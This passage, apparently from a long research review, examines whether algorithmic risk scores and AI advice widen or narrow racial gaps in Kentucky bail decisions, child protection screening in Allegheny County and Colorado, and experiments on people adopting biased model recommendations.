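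The legislature's choice of cut-off kept the racial gap in its recommendations small. Black defendants had an average risk score of 6.4 and white defendants 5.3, mostly because more of the Black defendants had missed court dates or had earlier felony or violent convictions. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to count as low-risk, so if the legislature had recommended leniency only for low-risk defendants, following its advice exactly would have produced a gap of that size. The legislature also recommended leniency for moderate-risk defendants, which reduced the gap to 3.3 percentage points.

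### Judges who responded less

An obvious explanation for the unequal response is that individual judges followed the advice for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. Judges could have known defendants' race, because the forms available to them at the time of the law recorded it. The eight recorded calls Albright listened to did not mention race explicitly, but they gave defendants' names.

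But most of the difference comes from judges responding differently to the law. When Albright allowed the response to vary by judge, the racial difference in the effect of the advice fell from 8.0 percentage points to 1.7, which was no longer statistically significant. Allowing it to vary by county reduced the difference to 2.4 points. The 1.7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it doesn't rule out some unequal treatment by individual judges.

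The racial mix of a judge's defendants depends heavily on the county. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Albright looked at the 114 judges who had made at least 50 decisions both before and after the law, and who handled 97.5% of the cases. A judge's response to the advice was 4.1 points smaller for each additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of their defendants. At that rate, a judge whose defendants were 35% Black would respond about 12 points less than one whose defendants were 5% Black, a large difference given that the average response was 15 points.

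Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges less political protection in racially mixed places. Kentucky elects its judges, and if voters in some counties are less willing to let judges blame the legislature for a bad outcome, judges there have less reason to follow the recommendation.

The evidence fits this theory but also fits others. Albright collected information on 94 of the judges, including their race, gender and experience, whether they had faced an opponent in the 2010 election, and how often the people they released had been rearrested. Accounting for these factors barely weakened the link between the Black share of defendants and the judge's response. The link lost statistical significance when Albright also accounted for county population and whether the county was rural, although the estimate was only moderately smaller. Urban judges may have ignored the advice for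 reasons unrelated to race, and 94 judges are too few to separate the two explanations. The Black share of defendants by itself explains less than a fifth of the variation in judges' responses.

### Does this count as amplification?

Risk scores widened the racial gap in Kentucky's court decisions if the baseline is the state's courts as a whole just before June 2011. By that measure, the gap grew from between 1 and 2 points to 9.3 points. Compared with each judge's own earlier decisions, however, the risk-score advice mostly reproduced the existing gap.

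The first, wider comparison concerns race as well as geography. As with the invented county's two courthouses, it describes what happened to defendants, and Kentucky's legislature wrote its recommendation for the whole state. The second comparison, within judges, matters more for choosing a remedy. Training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would do little to close a gap that arises mainly because some courts ignore the advice for everyone.

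Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80% of cases. The study therefore measures what happened when a recommendation was added to an existing score. It doesn't show whether the score itself had widened or narrowed the gap when Kentucky first adopted it.

The 9.3-point figure also does not estimate unwarranted disparity, which is the gap between equally risky defendants. Albright compared defendants with identical scores and found that white defendants who qualified for the advice consistently received lenient bail more often than Black defendants who qualified. But two people with the same score can pose different risks, and either could be the riskier one. If heavier policing gives Black defendants longer records, for example, a Black defendant may be less risky than a white one with the same score, and the gap between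 equally risky people would be larger than it appears.

Both groups received lenient bail more often under the new law. The overall rate for Black defendants rose by about 8 percentage points from 29.8%, which is a large improvement. A legislature might reasonably prefer this to the earlier system, where the gap was small because judges demanded money from about 70% of defendants in both groups.

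A racial gap in bail decisions may also be larger than the resulting gap in who stays in jail, because some defendants can pay bail. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) concluded that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had "little to no impact on incarceration rates", although both states' tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. It found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

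Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, the first of the Kentucky law, looked at whether defendants were released. According to Albright, Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law. Once she allowed each circuit court to change at its own pace, no change in racial disparity remained. This second result agrees with Albright's finding that the racial difference comes mostly from differences between courts, so it does not show that the law had no racial effect.

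### How reliable is the Kentucky result?

The study covers a long period after the law but less than three months before it. Kentucky changed how it calculated the score on 18 March 2011, and Albright left out earlier cases so that a score would mean the same thing throughout. This was sensible, but such a short period can't show much about whether the racial gap was already changing, or whether it usually changed between spring and summer.

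The short period also leaves few cases in some key groups. The data include 22,662 Black defendants over more than two years. If arrests came at a steady rate, only about 2,200 had bail decisions before the law, and fewer than 300 of those were high-risk. The estimate for Black defendants depends on comparing low- and moderate-risk people with this small group. The estimated racial difference is 8.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to 15, so the advice may have widened the gap slightly or substantially.

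The law also made other changes, including requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. If the citation rule removed more low-risk defendants from the courts in some counties than in others, it could have changed the racial gap in bail without changing how judges treated anyone. Albright used a list from the Louisville police to exclude offences that should have led to a citation. The law allowed officers some exceptions, so a few affected cases may remain.

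A harder problem is that the law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change may have come from new information instead of the recommendation. Albright's April 2025 version corrects for this and estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the cut-off, an increase of 30–40%. The correction doesn't cover the racial difference. If judges in counties with many Black defendants had already been using the risk levels more than other judges, the new requirement would have changed their decisions less, and part of the racial difference would not be due to how judges responded to the recommendation.

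Albright also tested whether the recommendation mattered by itself, by examining people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. A judge could see that they were low-risk without the official label, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points. This is good evidence that advice can change decisions without adding information. Again, the check doesn't compare Black and white defendants.

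The April 2025 version leaves out the racial analysis, including from its abstract and introduction, and concentrates on the narrower question of whether recommendations affect judges independently of predictions. The omission isn't a retraction, but the estimates of 17.5 and 9.4 points come from an older draft. That draft also describes a dataset of about 131,000 cases but reports results for 142,089, a small discrepancy it doesn't explain.

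These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but its direction is better supported. The pattern appears in both the raw rates and the statistical models, across nearly the whole range of scores that qualified for the advice, and only after the law took effect. Stevenson's earlier study, which used a different method and outcome, also found that courts with more white defendants responded more.

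### Virginia and Florida

Evidence from Virginia's sentencing score is less clear. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the score had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but that the racial gap widened in the courts that responded most to it.

These two findings can both be true. Suppose the gap widened by 4 percentage points in a quarter of Virginia's courts and didn't change elsewhere. If caseloads and their racial mix were similar across courts, the statewide gap would widen by only 1 point, which a study could easily miss. The result for responsive courts is weaker evidence than a statewide effect would be, because those courts chose to use the score and may have differed in other ways. Dividing courts into several groups also makes it more likely that researchers will find a difference by chance. Unlike Dane County, Kentucky and Virginia didn't randomise the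 advice, but Dane County's trial was too small to settle the question of race.

Kentucky's racial gap grew because the courts with the most Black defendants followed lenient advice least often. The Virginia result, if it is real, has a different cause, because the gap there grew where judges used the score most. Persuading every judge to follow the advice could therefore narrow the gap in Kentucky and widen it in Virginia.

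Virginia's judges also reduced an age disparity that the tool would have created. The score counted youth as a sign of higher risk. If judges had been required to follow it exactly, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It actually rose by 4 points, presumably because many judges think young people deserve some leniency even when they are more likely to reoffend.

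In Broward County, Florida, the scores themselves seem to have contributed to the racial gap. Bahl and Topaz report in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* that the overall incarceration rate fell, while differences in scores between racial groups widened the gap in confinement. As in Kentucky, risk scores were associated with greater leniency overall but also greater inequality. A new score might help in Broward County, but in Kentucky it would do little unless more judges used it.

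### Would the algorithm do better alone?

If judges' uneven responses to risk scores widen racial gaps, one solution is to give judges less freedom to override the algorithm. Whether this would improve decisions depends on how good their overrides are.

The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied this in bail courts. Like Arnold and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of defendants to judges to estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. They then compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. The release rates had to match because judges who release fewer people usually see less misconduct, even if they are bad at telling who is risky.

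About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. This means that if the algorithm would detain 100 people and a judge released 20 of them, releasing 20 chosen by lottery would typically have led to about as much misconduct.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. Albright cites a related finding by the same economists, that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, even though the arrest doesn't change the risk that other defendants pose.

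A ban on overrides would therefore improve the decisions of most of these judges and worsen those of the best ones. A court could restrict only the others, but it would need many cases to identify the best judges reliably. The finding also doesn't establish whether Kentucky's less responsive judges were wrong to ignore the advice, because Albright's racial analysis measures what they decided, not how well those decisions turned out.

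The best-known argument for relying on an algorithm comes from a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. As Albright summarises it, letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that such gains were possible while also narrowing racial gaps.

Arnold and colleagues found a larger unwarranted disparity in an algorithm's release recommendations than in the decisions of New York City's judges, but the algorithm they tested used one cut-off for everyone and had no data on race. The simulation shows what a designer could achieve by choosing how to turn predictions into decisions, for example by requiring the same release rate for every racial group. A court that wanted the narrower gap might need different cut-offs for different groups, which could be illegal.

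Both results also describe a system in which the model alone decides, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a judge. In Kentucky, about 87% of Black defendants would have received lenient bail if the recommendation had decided every case, but about 38% received it when judges were free to override the recommendation.

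## Did risk scores narrow racial gaps in child protection?

Evidence from child protection mostly suggests that risk scores narrowed racial gaps, whereas in Kentucky a small racial gap in judges' bail decisions grew after they received advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff investigated reports about Black children much more often than reports about white children. That gap appears to have narrowed after the county introduced a risk score in August 2016, although researchers disagree about how much.

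### From a phone call to an investigation

Teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours call a hotline when they suspect that someone is mistreating a child. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report of abuse, but hotline staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect. A screener notes what the caller said, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the supervisor decides to investigate, a different worker visits the home. In the most serious cases, a court orders that the child be placed in foster care.

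The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Its first version used two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the agency didn't investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the household. The county dropped the first model in 2018, and the score now predicts only removal. A score of 20 means that a child is in the riskiest 5%, not that removal is certain. In a similar tool in Colorado, a score of 20 corresponds to a 48% chance of removal and a score of 15 to a 14% chance.

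For most families the score is only advice. But if the removal score is 18 or more, staff must investigate unless a supervisor approves an exception.

The tool doesn't use race, but critics suspect its training data is biased because both the inputs and the target come partly from earlier decisions about families. Prior reports raise a family's score, and some doctors report possible abuse more readily when a child is Black. The target is removal to foster care. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a caseworker points out that only the agency can remove children, so its involvement with a family makes removal more likely. Foster care is therefore an imperfect measure of maltreatment, just as cost was an imperfect measure of illness in the hospital algorithm.

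The scores do seem to contain real information about danger. Grimon and Mills (2026) found in *Better Together?* that Colorado children with higher scores had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. The developers had no access to those hospital records, so the model can't have been trained on them.

### Before and after in Allegheny County

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the most detailed study of the tool's effect on racial gaps. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the tool. The researchers compared reports about Black and white children before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that staff could choose to investigate or not.

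| Outcome | Black–white gap before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigation, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Removal within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The gap narrowed mainly because staff investigated a smaller share of reports about Black children. The overall investigation rate fell by about 4 percentage points for those reports and by less than 1 point for reports about white children.

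Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the unwarranted disparity, treating entry into foster care within six months as a sign that a child had been in danger at home. They could calculate only a range because the county didn't assign reports to screeners at random. The estimated disparity fell from about 9–10 points before the tool to about 6–7 points afterwards, so most of it remained.

The comparison depends on parallel trends in investigation rates for Black and white families, which other changes could have disrupted. Pennsylvania had recently widened its definition of child abuse and its list of people who must report it, and the opioid crisis was affecting mainly white communities. The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation, who made it and whether it involved drugs or alcohol. They found no consistent trend in the racial gap before 2016. The large effect among high-scoring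 families supports their interpretation, because any other cause would have had to affect mostly those same families.

However, the overall racial gap in investigations fell sharply when the tool arrived, then widened again in later years. The reduction lasted only among high-scoring reports. The 3.3-point figure is an average over about three years, so it may overstate the lasting effect.

For removals, the researchers could also use abuse reports as a comparison group, since staff must investigate those with or without the tool. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals among the other reports shrank by 1.7 points, or 48%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1, so the result is significant only at the looser 10% level. The county's records of abuse reports begin only in 2015, so they cover just a short period before the tool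 was introduced.

Investigators didn't see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool led staff to investigate more white families at high risk of removal. After it was introduced, the share of reports that staff declined to investigate but that were followed by a removal within six months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These declines suggest that staff made better decisions for both groups, provided that removals and confirmed allegations are fair measures of maltreatment.

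### How a default can narrow a gap

A default tied to the score could narrow the gap even though Black families receive high scores more often. In an invented example, 40% of reports about group A and 25% of reports about group B get a high score. Staff investigate 40% of the lower-scoring reports in both groups. Among high-scoring reports, they investigate 70% in group A and 60% in group B. The overall investigation rates are 52% for group A and 45% for group B, a gap of 7 points.

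A default then raises the investigation rate for high-scoring reports to 80% in both groups. The overall rates become 56% and 50%, so the gap falls to 6 points. But if staff had already investigated 60% of high-scoring reports in both groups, the gap would have started at 3 points, and the same default would have doubled it to 6.

The default helps in the first case because staff treated families with similar scores differently. This seems to have been true in Allegheny County, where the gap among reports with scores of 18 to 20 was 9.2 points before the county adopted the tool. A county whose staff already treated such families alike could get the opposite result.

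### What the score would have done alone

In the invented example, investigating every high-scoring report and no others would produce a 15-point gap, more than twice the gap in the staff's decisions. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in Allegheny County when they compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

Shortly before Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues presented their original paper, the county told them that some of its data contained errors, including identification numbers that could belong to more than one child. They repeated the analysis with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

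| System | Original: Black, white | Original gap | Corrected: Black, white | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5%, 41.2% | 11.3 points | 50.5%, 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8%, 52.8% | 9.0 points | 50.2%, 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 71.0%, 51.0% | 20.0 points | 67.9%, 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In both versions, the score alone would have produced more than twice the racial gap that workers produced when using it. In the corrected version, though, relying on the score alone would also have led to more investigations, covering about 59% of the Black and white children compared with about 47% under the workers. A much stricter rule, limited to children whose scores triggered the default, would have led to investigations of 27% of them, with a gap of 11.7 points. A rule matched to the workers' rate would therefore probably still have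 had a larger gap than theirs.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the exercise is purely theoretical, because the county never designed the tool to act without people. That is a good answer to anyone who cites the 17.9-point gap as evidence of how the tool affected families, but it is less reassuring to critics such as the writer Virginia Eubanks, who fear that an agency short of money might automate the decisions.

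The corrected figures also make the tool's benefit look smaller. The gap in workers' decisions fell by only 0.7 points after the tool was introduced, compared with the 3.3 points that Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate. Part of the difference may be because Stapleton and colleagues counted children instead of reports, started in 2015 instead of 2010, and did not adjust for changes in the kinds of report. Cheng and colleagues had already warned that the tool might not have caused the fall they observed. The gap did not widen in any of the studies, but the size of any improvement depends heavily on the data and the period.

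The correction also reversed a comparison of accuracy. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate. This weakens a prominent argument for the tool, which an ethics review for the county had defended as more accurate than any alternative.

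### How workers corrected the score

Workers overrode the score in both directions, and both kinds of override narrowed the racial gap. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children despite scores of 15 or more. They investigated 13.1% of all Black children and, judging by the paper's totals, about 19.5% of all white children despite lower scores.

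Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors to find out why. Many said the score relied too much on a family's history with public agencies and too little on the current allegation. One caseworker wanted to override a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. Five caseworkers said they considered racial bias in who gets reported, but others said race played no part in their decisions. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the period covered by the data, so workers may have misremembered their earlier reasoning.

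A software fault provides evidence that doesn't depend on memory. For more than a year after the launch, the tool read some records incorrectly, often as zeros, and displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones staff should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of the cases the tool labelled as mandatory investigations, but only 57% of those it labelled by mistake.

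Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that staff had recognised real problems. Staff could still read the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Those who have always had a score might be less likely to notice its mistakes.

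De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in the overall racial gap after the tool's launch. Staff investigated more of the cases that qualified for the default among both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. The study also found no sign that staff followed the tool more readily when it recommended investigating Black families.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

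Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The trial randomized by household whether the team had access to a score, and the households included 4,681 children in total. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The score did not set a default decision, and teams could ignore it.

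Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, a fall of 0.034 admissions per child from an average of 0.166. The result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit improved significantly (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them.

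The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had the tool, compared with about 6% when they did not. With the tool, the teams' notes also referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left the teams more time to think about the current allegation.

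In the trial, the tool appeared to narrow a large racial gap, but the sample of Black children was small. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial, about 4%, were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. With a group that small, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. Across all scores, investigations of Black children fell by 13 points with the tool, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

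The trial also measured gaps in harm, which matter more to children than gaps in investigations. When teams had no score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had worse results on the hospital index than other children. The estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command. The trial therefore gives better evidence that the tool helped children overall than that it narrowed these gaps.

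Grimon and Mills also calculated which children would have been investigated based on the score alone, keeping the overall investigation rate at 30%. They would have included significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without the score. The estimated gap for Black children was also smaller when teams used the score than when they worked without it or when selection was based on the score alone. As in Allegheny County, the score seems to have been more useful for informing the teams' decisions than it would have been for replacing them.

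### Objections that a smaller gap doesn't answer

Some critics object to these tools even if they narrow racial gaps. An investigation brings the state into a family's home and can be traumatic, so these critics see ranking families for investigation as a threat to civil liberties. Narrowing a gap by investigating more white families would not answer this objection and could strengthen it. The researcher J. Khadijah Abdurahman argues that debates about whether such tools are fair ignore the structural problems behind them.

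Another objection is that the scores may count disability and poverty against families. The first Allegheny model used records of public mental health and addiction treatment, which parents with private insurance may not have. It could therefore treat a disability, or the decision to seek help for one, as a sign of danger. In response to a related complaint about poverty, the county noted that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. Poorer families could still score higher overall, because they may have more of the other records that raise the score. The Colorado tool excluded disability as an input, but its other inputs may be correlated with disability.

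*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports objections from Richard Wexler, a long-time critic of these tools, but also cites research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses. Oregon stopped using its tool, and California abandoned plans for one, partly because of concerns about race.

Outside reviews have not fully resolved the dispute. Allegheny County commissioned an evaluation of its tool from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince. According to Cheng and colleagues, the evaluation found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy.

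The two most favourable studies have ties to the tools' developers. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they still work with Allegheny County and have interests in Social Data Analytics, a consulting company. They also lead the research programme that includes Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial. Vaithianathan and colleagues built the Colorado tool, and their research centre supplied the trial's scores and random assignments. These ties are a reason to want replication by outsiders, but they don't invalidate the results. Grimon and Mills registered their trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the developers did not control.

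Cheng and colleagues relied on Allegheny County for data and access to staff, but say they did their analysis independently. De-Arteaga and colleagues also worked with the county, and Chouldechova had earlier co-written a paper about the tool with Vaithianathan.

### Why might the results differ from bail?

Risk scores seem to have narrowed racial gaps in child protection, whereas advice widened one in Kentucky. Several differences might explain this contrast, but the places differ in too many ways for existing studies to separate the causes.

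The size of the racial gap before the tool was introduced may matter most. Kentucky had almost no gap before the advice, so uneven use of the advice could easily create one. In Allegheny County, staff decisions already showed a large gap, including among families with the same score, so the tool could narrow it.

How the work was organised may also matter. Kentucky's judges worked in separate courts, and judges with more Black defendants followed the advice less. Allegheny County's screeners shared a central office and handled reports from the whole county, so differences between places were less likely to produce racial gaps. After the tool arrived, the racial gaps in individual screeners' decisions also became more similar.

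Overriding the advice was easier in Kentucky, where a judge only had to give a brief reason, than in Allegheny County, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the default. Allegheny's largest improvement came among the families covered by the default. But Colorado had no default, and its estimated improvement came among low-scoring Black children. If that result is real, a default can't fully explain the improvements.

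Judges and social workers also face different pressures. Kentucky's judges stand for election and make bail decisions within minutes, while hotline staff can consult detailed records and discuss difficult cases with colleagues. In Colorado, the tool reduced some gaps more when larger teams used it, but the county did not assign team sizes at random. A trial that randomly varied both the default and team size could show whether either narrows the gap.

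## Do people take on the bias of a model that advises them?

Most of the experiments below find that biased advice makes decisions more biased, but the effect ranges from slight to so strong that people almost always follow the advice. Experiments let researchers set the bias themselves and compare people who get the advice with similar people who don't. Studies of Kentucky and Allegheny County can't show how people would have responded to fairer or less fair advice, because nobody deliberately varied the bias of the scores there.

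A recruiter might accept a model's biased recommendation about one applicant and still judge the next as before, or might gradually learn the bias and apply it to applicants the model never scored. Any learned bias would remain after the model was switched off, so experimenters have to test for both effects.

### Learning a skew from a machine

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer for 53.1% of them. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65.3% of new sets "more sad".

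The model exaggerated the skew because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" for every set. The blurred cooking photographs described earlier show the same effect.

Another 50 people then did the task with the model as their adviser. In each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and decided whether to change their own. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answer, which people gave before seeing the model's answer for that set of faces. They also ran a version of the experiment with people in place of the model.

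| Share of sets judged "more sad" (true share 50%) | Chain with a model | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Model or people trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Final group before advice | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Final group's own answers while receiving advice | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The final group's bias grew as they worked with the model. In the last 50 trials, they answered "more sad" 61.4% of the time, about three-quarters of the way from their starting rate to the model's. In the chain with people only, the change was small and not statistically significant. The final group learned much of the model's exaggeration but didn't add to it, so the amplification in this chain came from the model. Glickman and Sharot call the result a feedback loop, although they didn't train a second model on the final group's answers.

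People also deferred more to advice that they thought came from a machine. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 33% of the time if it was the model and 11% if it was another person. When the researchers swapped the labels, people switched in 32% of disagreements with human answers labelled as AI and 17% of disagreements with the model's answers labelled as human. Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice without questioning it "automation bias". But it may have been reasonable to expect software to be better than people at judging 12 faces in half a second.

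An accurate adviser, by contrast, improved people's judgements. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right. After they practised with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. After they practised with one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, an increase of less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias. In a longer version with 50 people, the overestimate reached 5 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, although people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

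Glickman and Sharot also tested a social bias, using pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked briefly at the generated pictures and chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The change is weaker evidence about decisions than its size suggests, because participants were judging who was likely to hold a job, not choosing whom to hire. They may have treated the pictures as information about who holds that job.

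### Screening applicants with a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants for interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from another racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Each participant did one round without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI system.

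The system recommended one applicant from each of the two groups when its advice was neutral, and two from the same group when its advice was severely biased. The researchers based a moderate level of bias on how often three real language models preferred white applicants in a similar task. They also tested the same bias in reverse.

| Advice | Chose more white applicants, high-status jobs | Chose more white applicants, low-status jobs |
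|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly between no advice and neutral advice. When the system was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between its choices and those of the participants it advised. For high-status jobs, for example, the system favoured white applicants about 74% of the time and participants 75%.

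The 90% figure is easy to misread because participants who avoided the unsuitable applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Even someone who completely followed severely biased advice would still interview one person from the group it recommended against. If 90% of participants choose two white applicants and 10% choose one, 95% of white applicants get an interview, compared with 55% of those from the other group. This gap is 40 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Without advice, the gap for these jobs was less than 1 point.

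Wilson and colleagues also asked whether people would resist the bias if they first took an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly someone pairs, for example, white faces with high status, and employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first made participants up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. This is weak support for such training, because none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. The test also had no significant effect on how closely people followed the recommendations.

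Participants' scores on the test, stated beliefs about race and hiring experience did not help predict their choices either. Their opinion of the advice did, but a low opinion only partly protected them from its influence. Even when people called the recommendations poor, severe advice against white applicants made them about 45 points less likely to favour those applicants for high-status jobs.

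The experiment made it easy to defer to the system. The four suitable applicants were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following its advice. They also earned $8.65 whomever they chose. Advice would probably have less influence where one applicant was plainly better or where a bad choice had consequences for the recruiter.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closer to those conditions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that tested their trustworthiness, and the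 professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

Some participants decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. This bias came from training the model on the applicants' results, and the researchers had not added it deliberately. They warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

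The professionals followed the advice much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

Even so, the advice changed which gender they favoured. Professionals favoured women when deciding alone, neither gender with the fair model, and men with the generic model. Advice can reverse a small preference even if people rarely follow it. Suppose recruiters choose the woman in 53% of pairs of one man and one woman. If they start following a model that always picks the man, but only in one pair in ten, they will choose the woman in about 48% of pairs.

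The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded from this study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The results support that conclusion, but they are less clear on Gaudeul and colleagues' suggestion that people use advice selectively to justify their own prejudices. Professionals who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality chose it more often, but this link was equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no model.

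The form of the advice may also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants decided whether to call the police to help someone in crisis. Without advice, participants' decisions did not differ significantly by the person's race or religion. Biased advice that told them what to do skewed their decisions by race and religion, but biased advice that only described the situation did not.

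### When a score changes how much risk matters

A prediction can affect decisions even without a recommendation. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that seeing a risk score changed how much weight people gave to risk. Correcting the score will help if judges are copying its errors, such as overstating the risk posed by Black defendants. But if seeing the score makes judges care more about risk and less about, say, the harm of jailing someone before trial, the racial gap can widen even when every prediction is accurate.

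To tell these effects apart, Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans with no special expertise. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Some people in each group, chosen at random, saw a computer's estimate of the risk. Some participants estimated the risk and others made the decisions, because asking the same people to do both would have drawn their attention to risk even without a computer's estimate.

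In the bail task, participants who saw the score responded more strongly to differences in risk. Green and Chen's fitted model gives the following chances of detention for two defendants, one whom people consider a 30% risk and one whom they consider a 60% risk.

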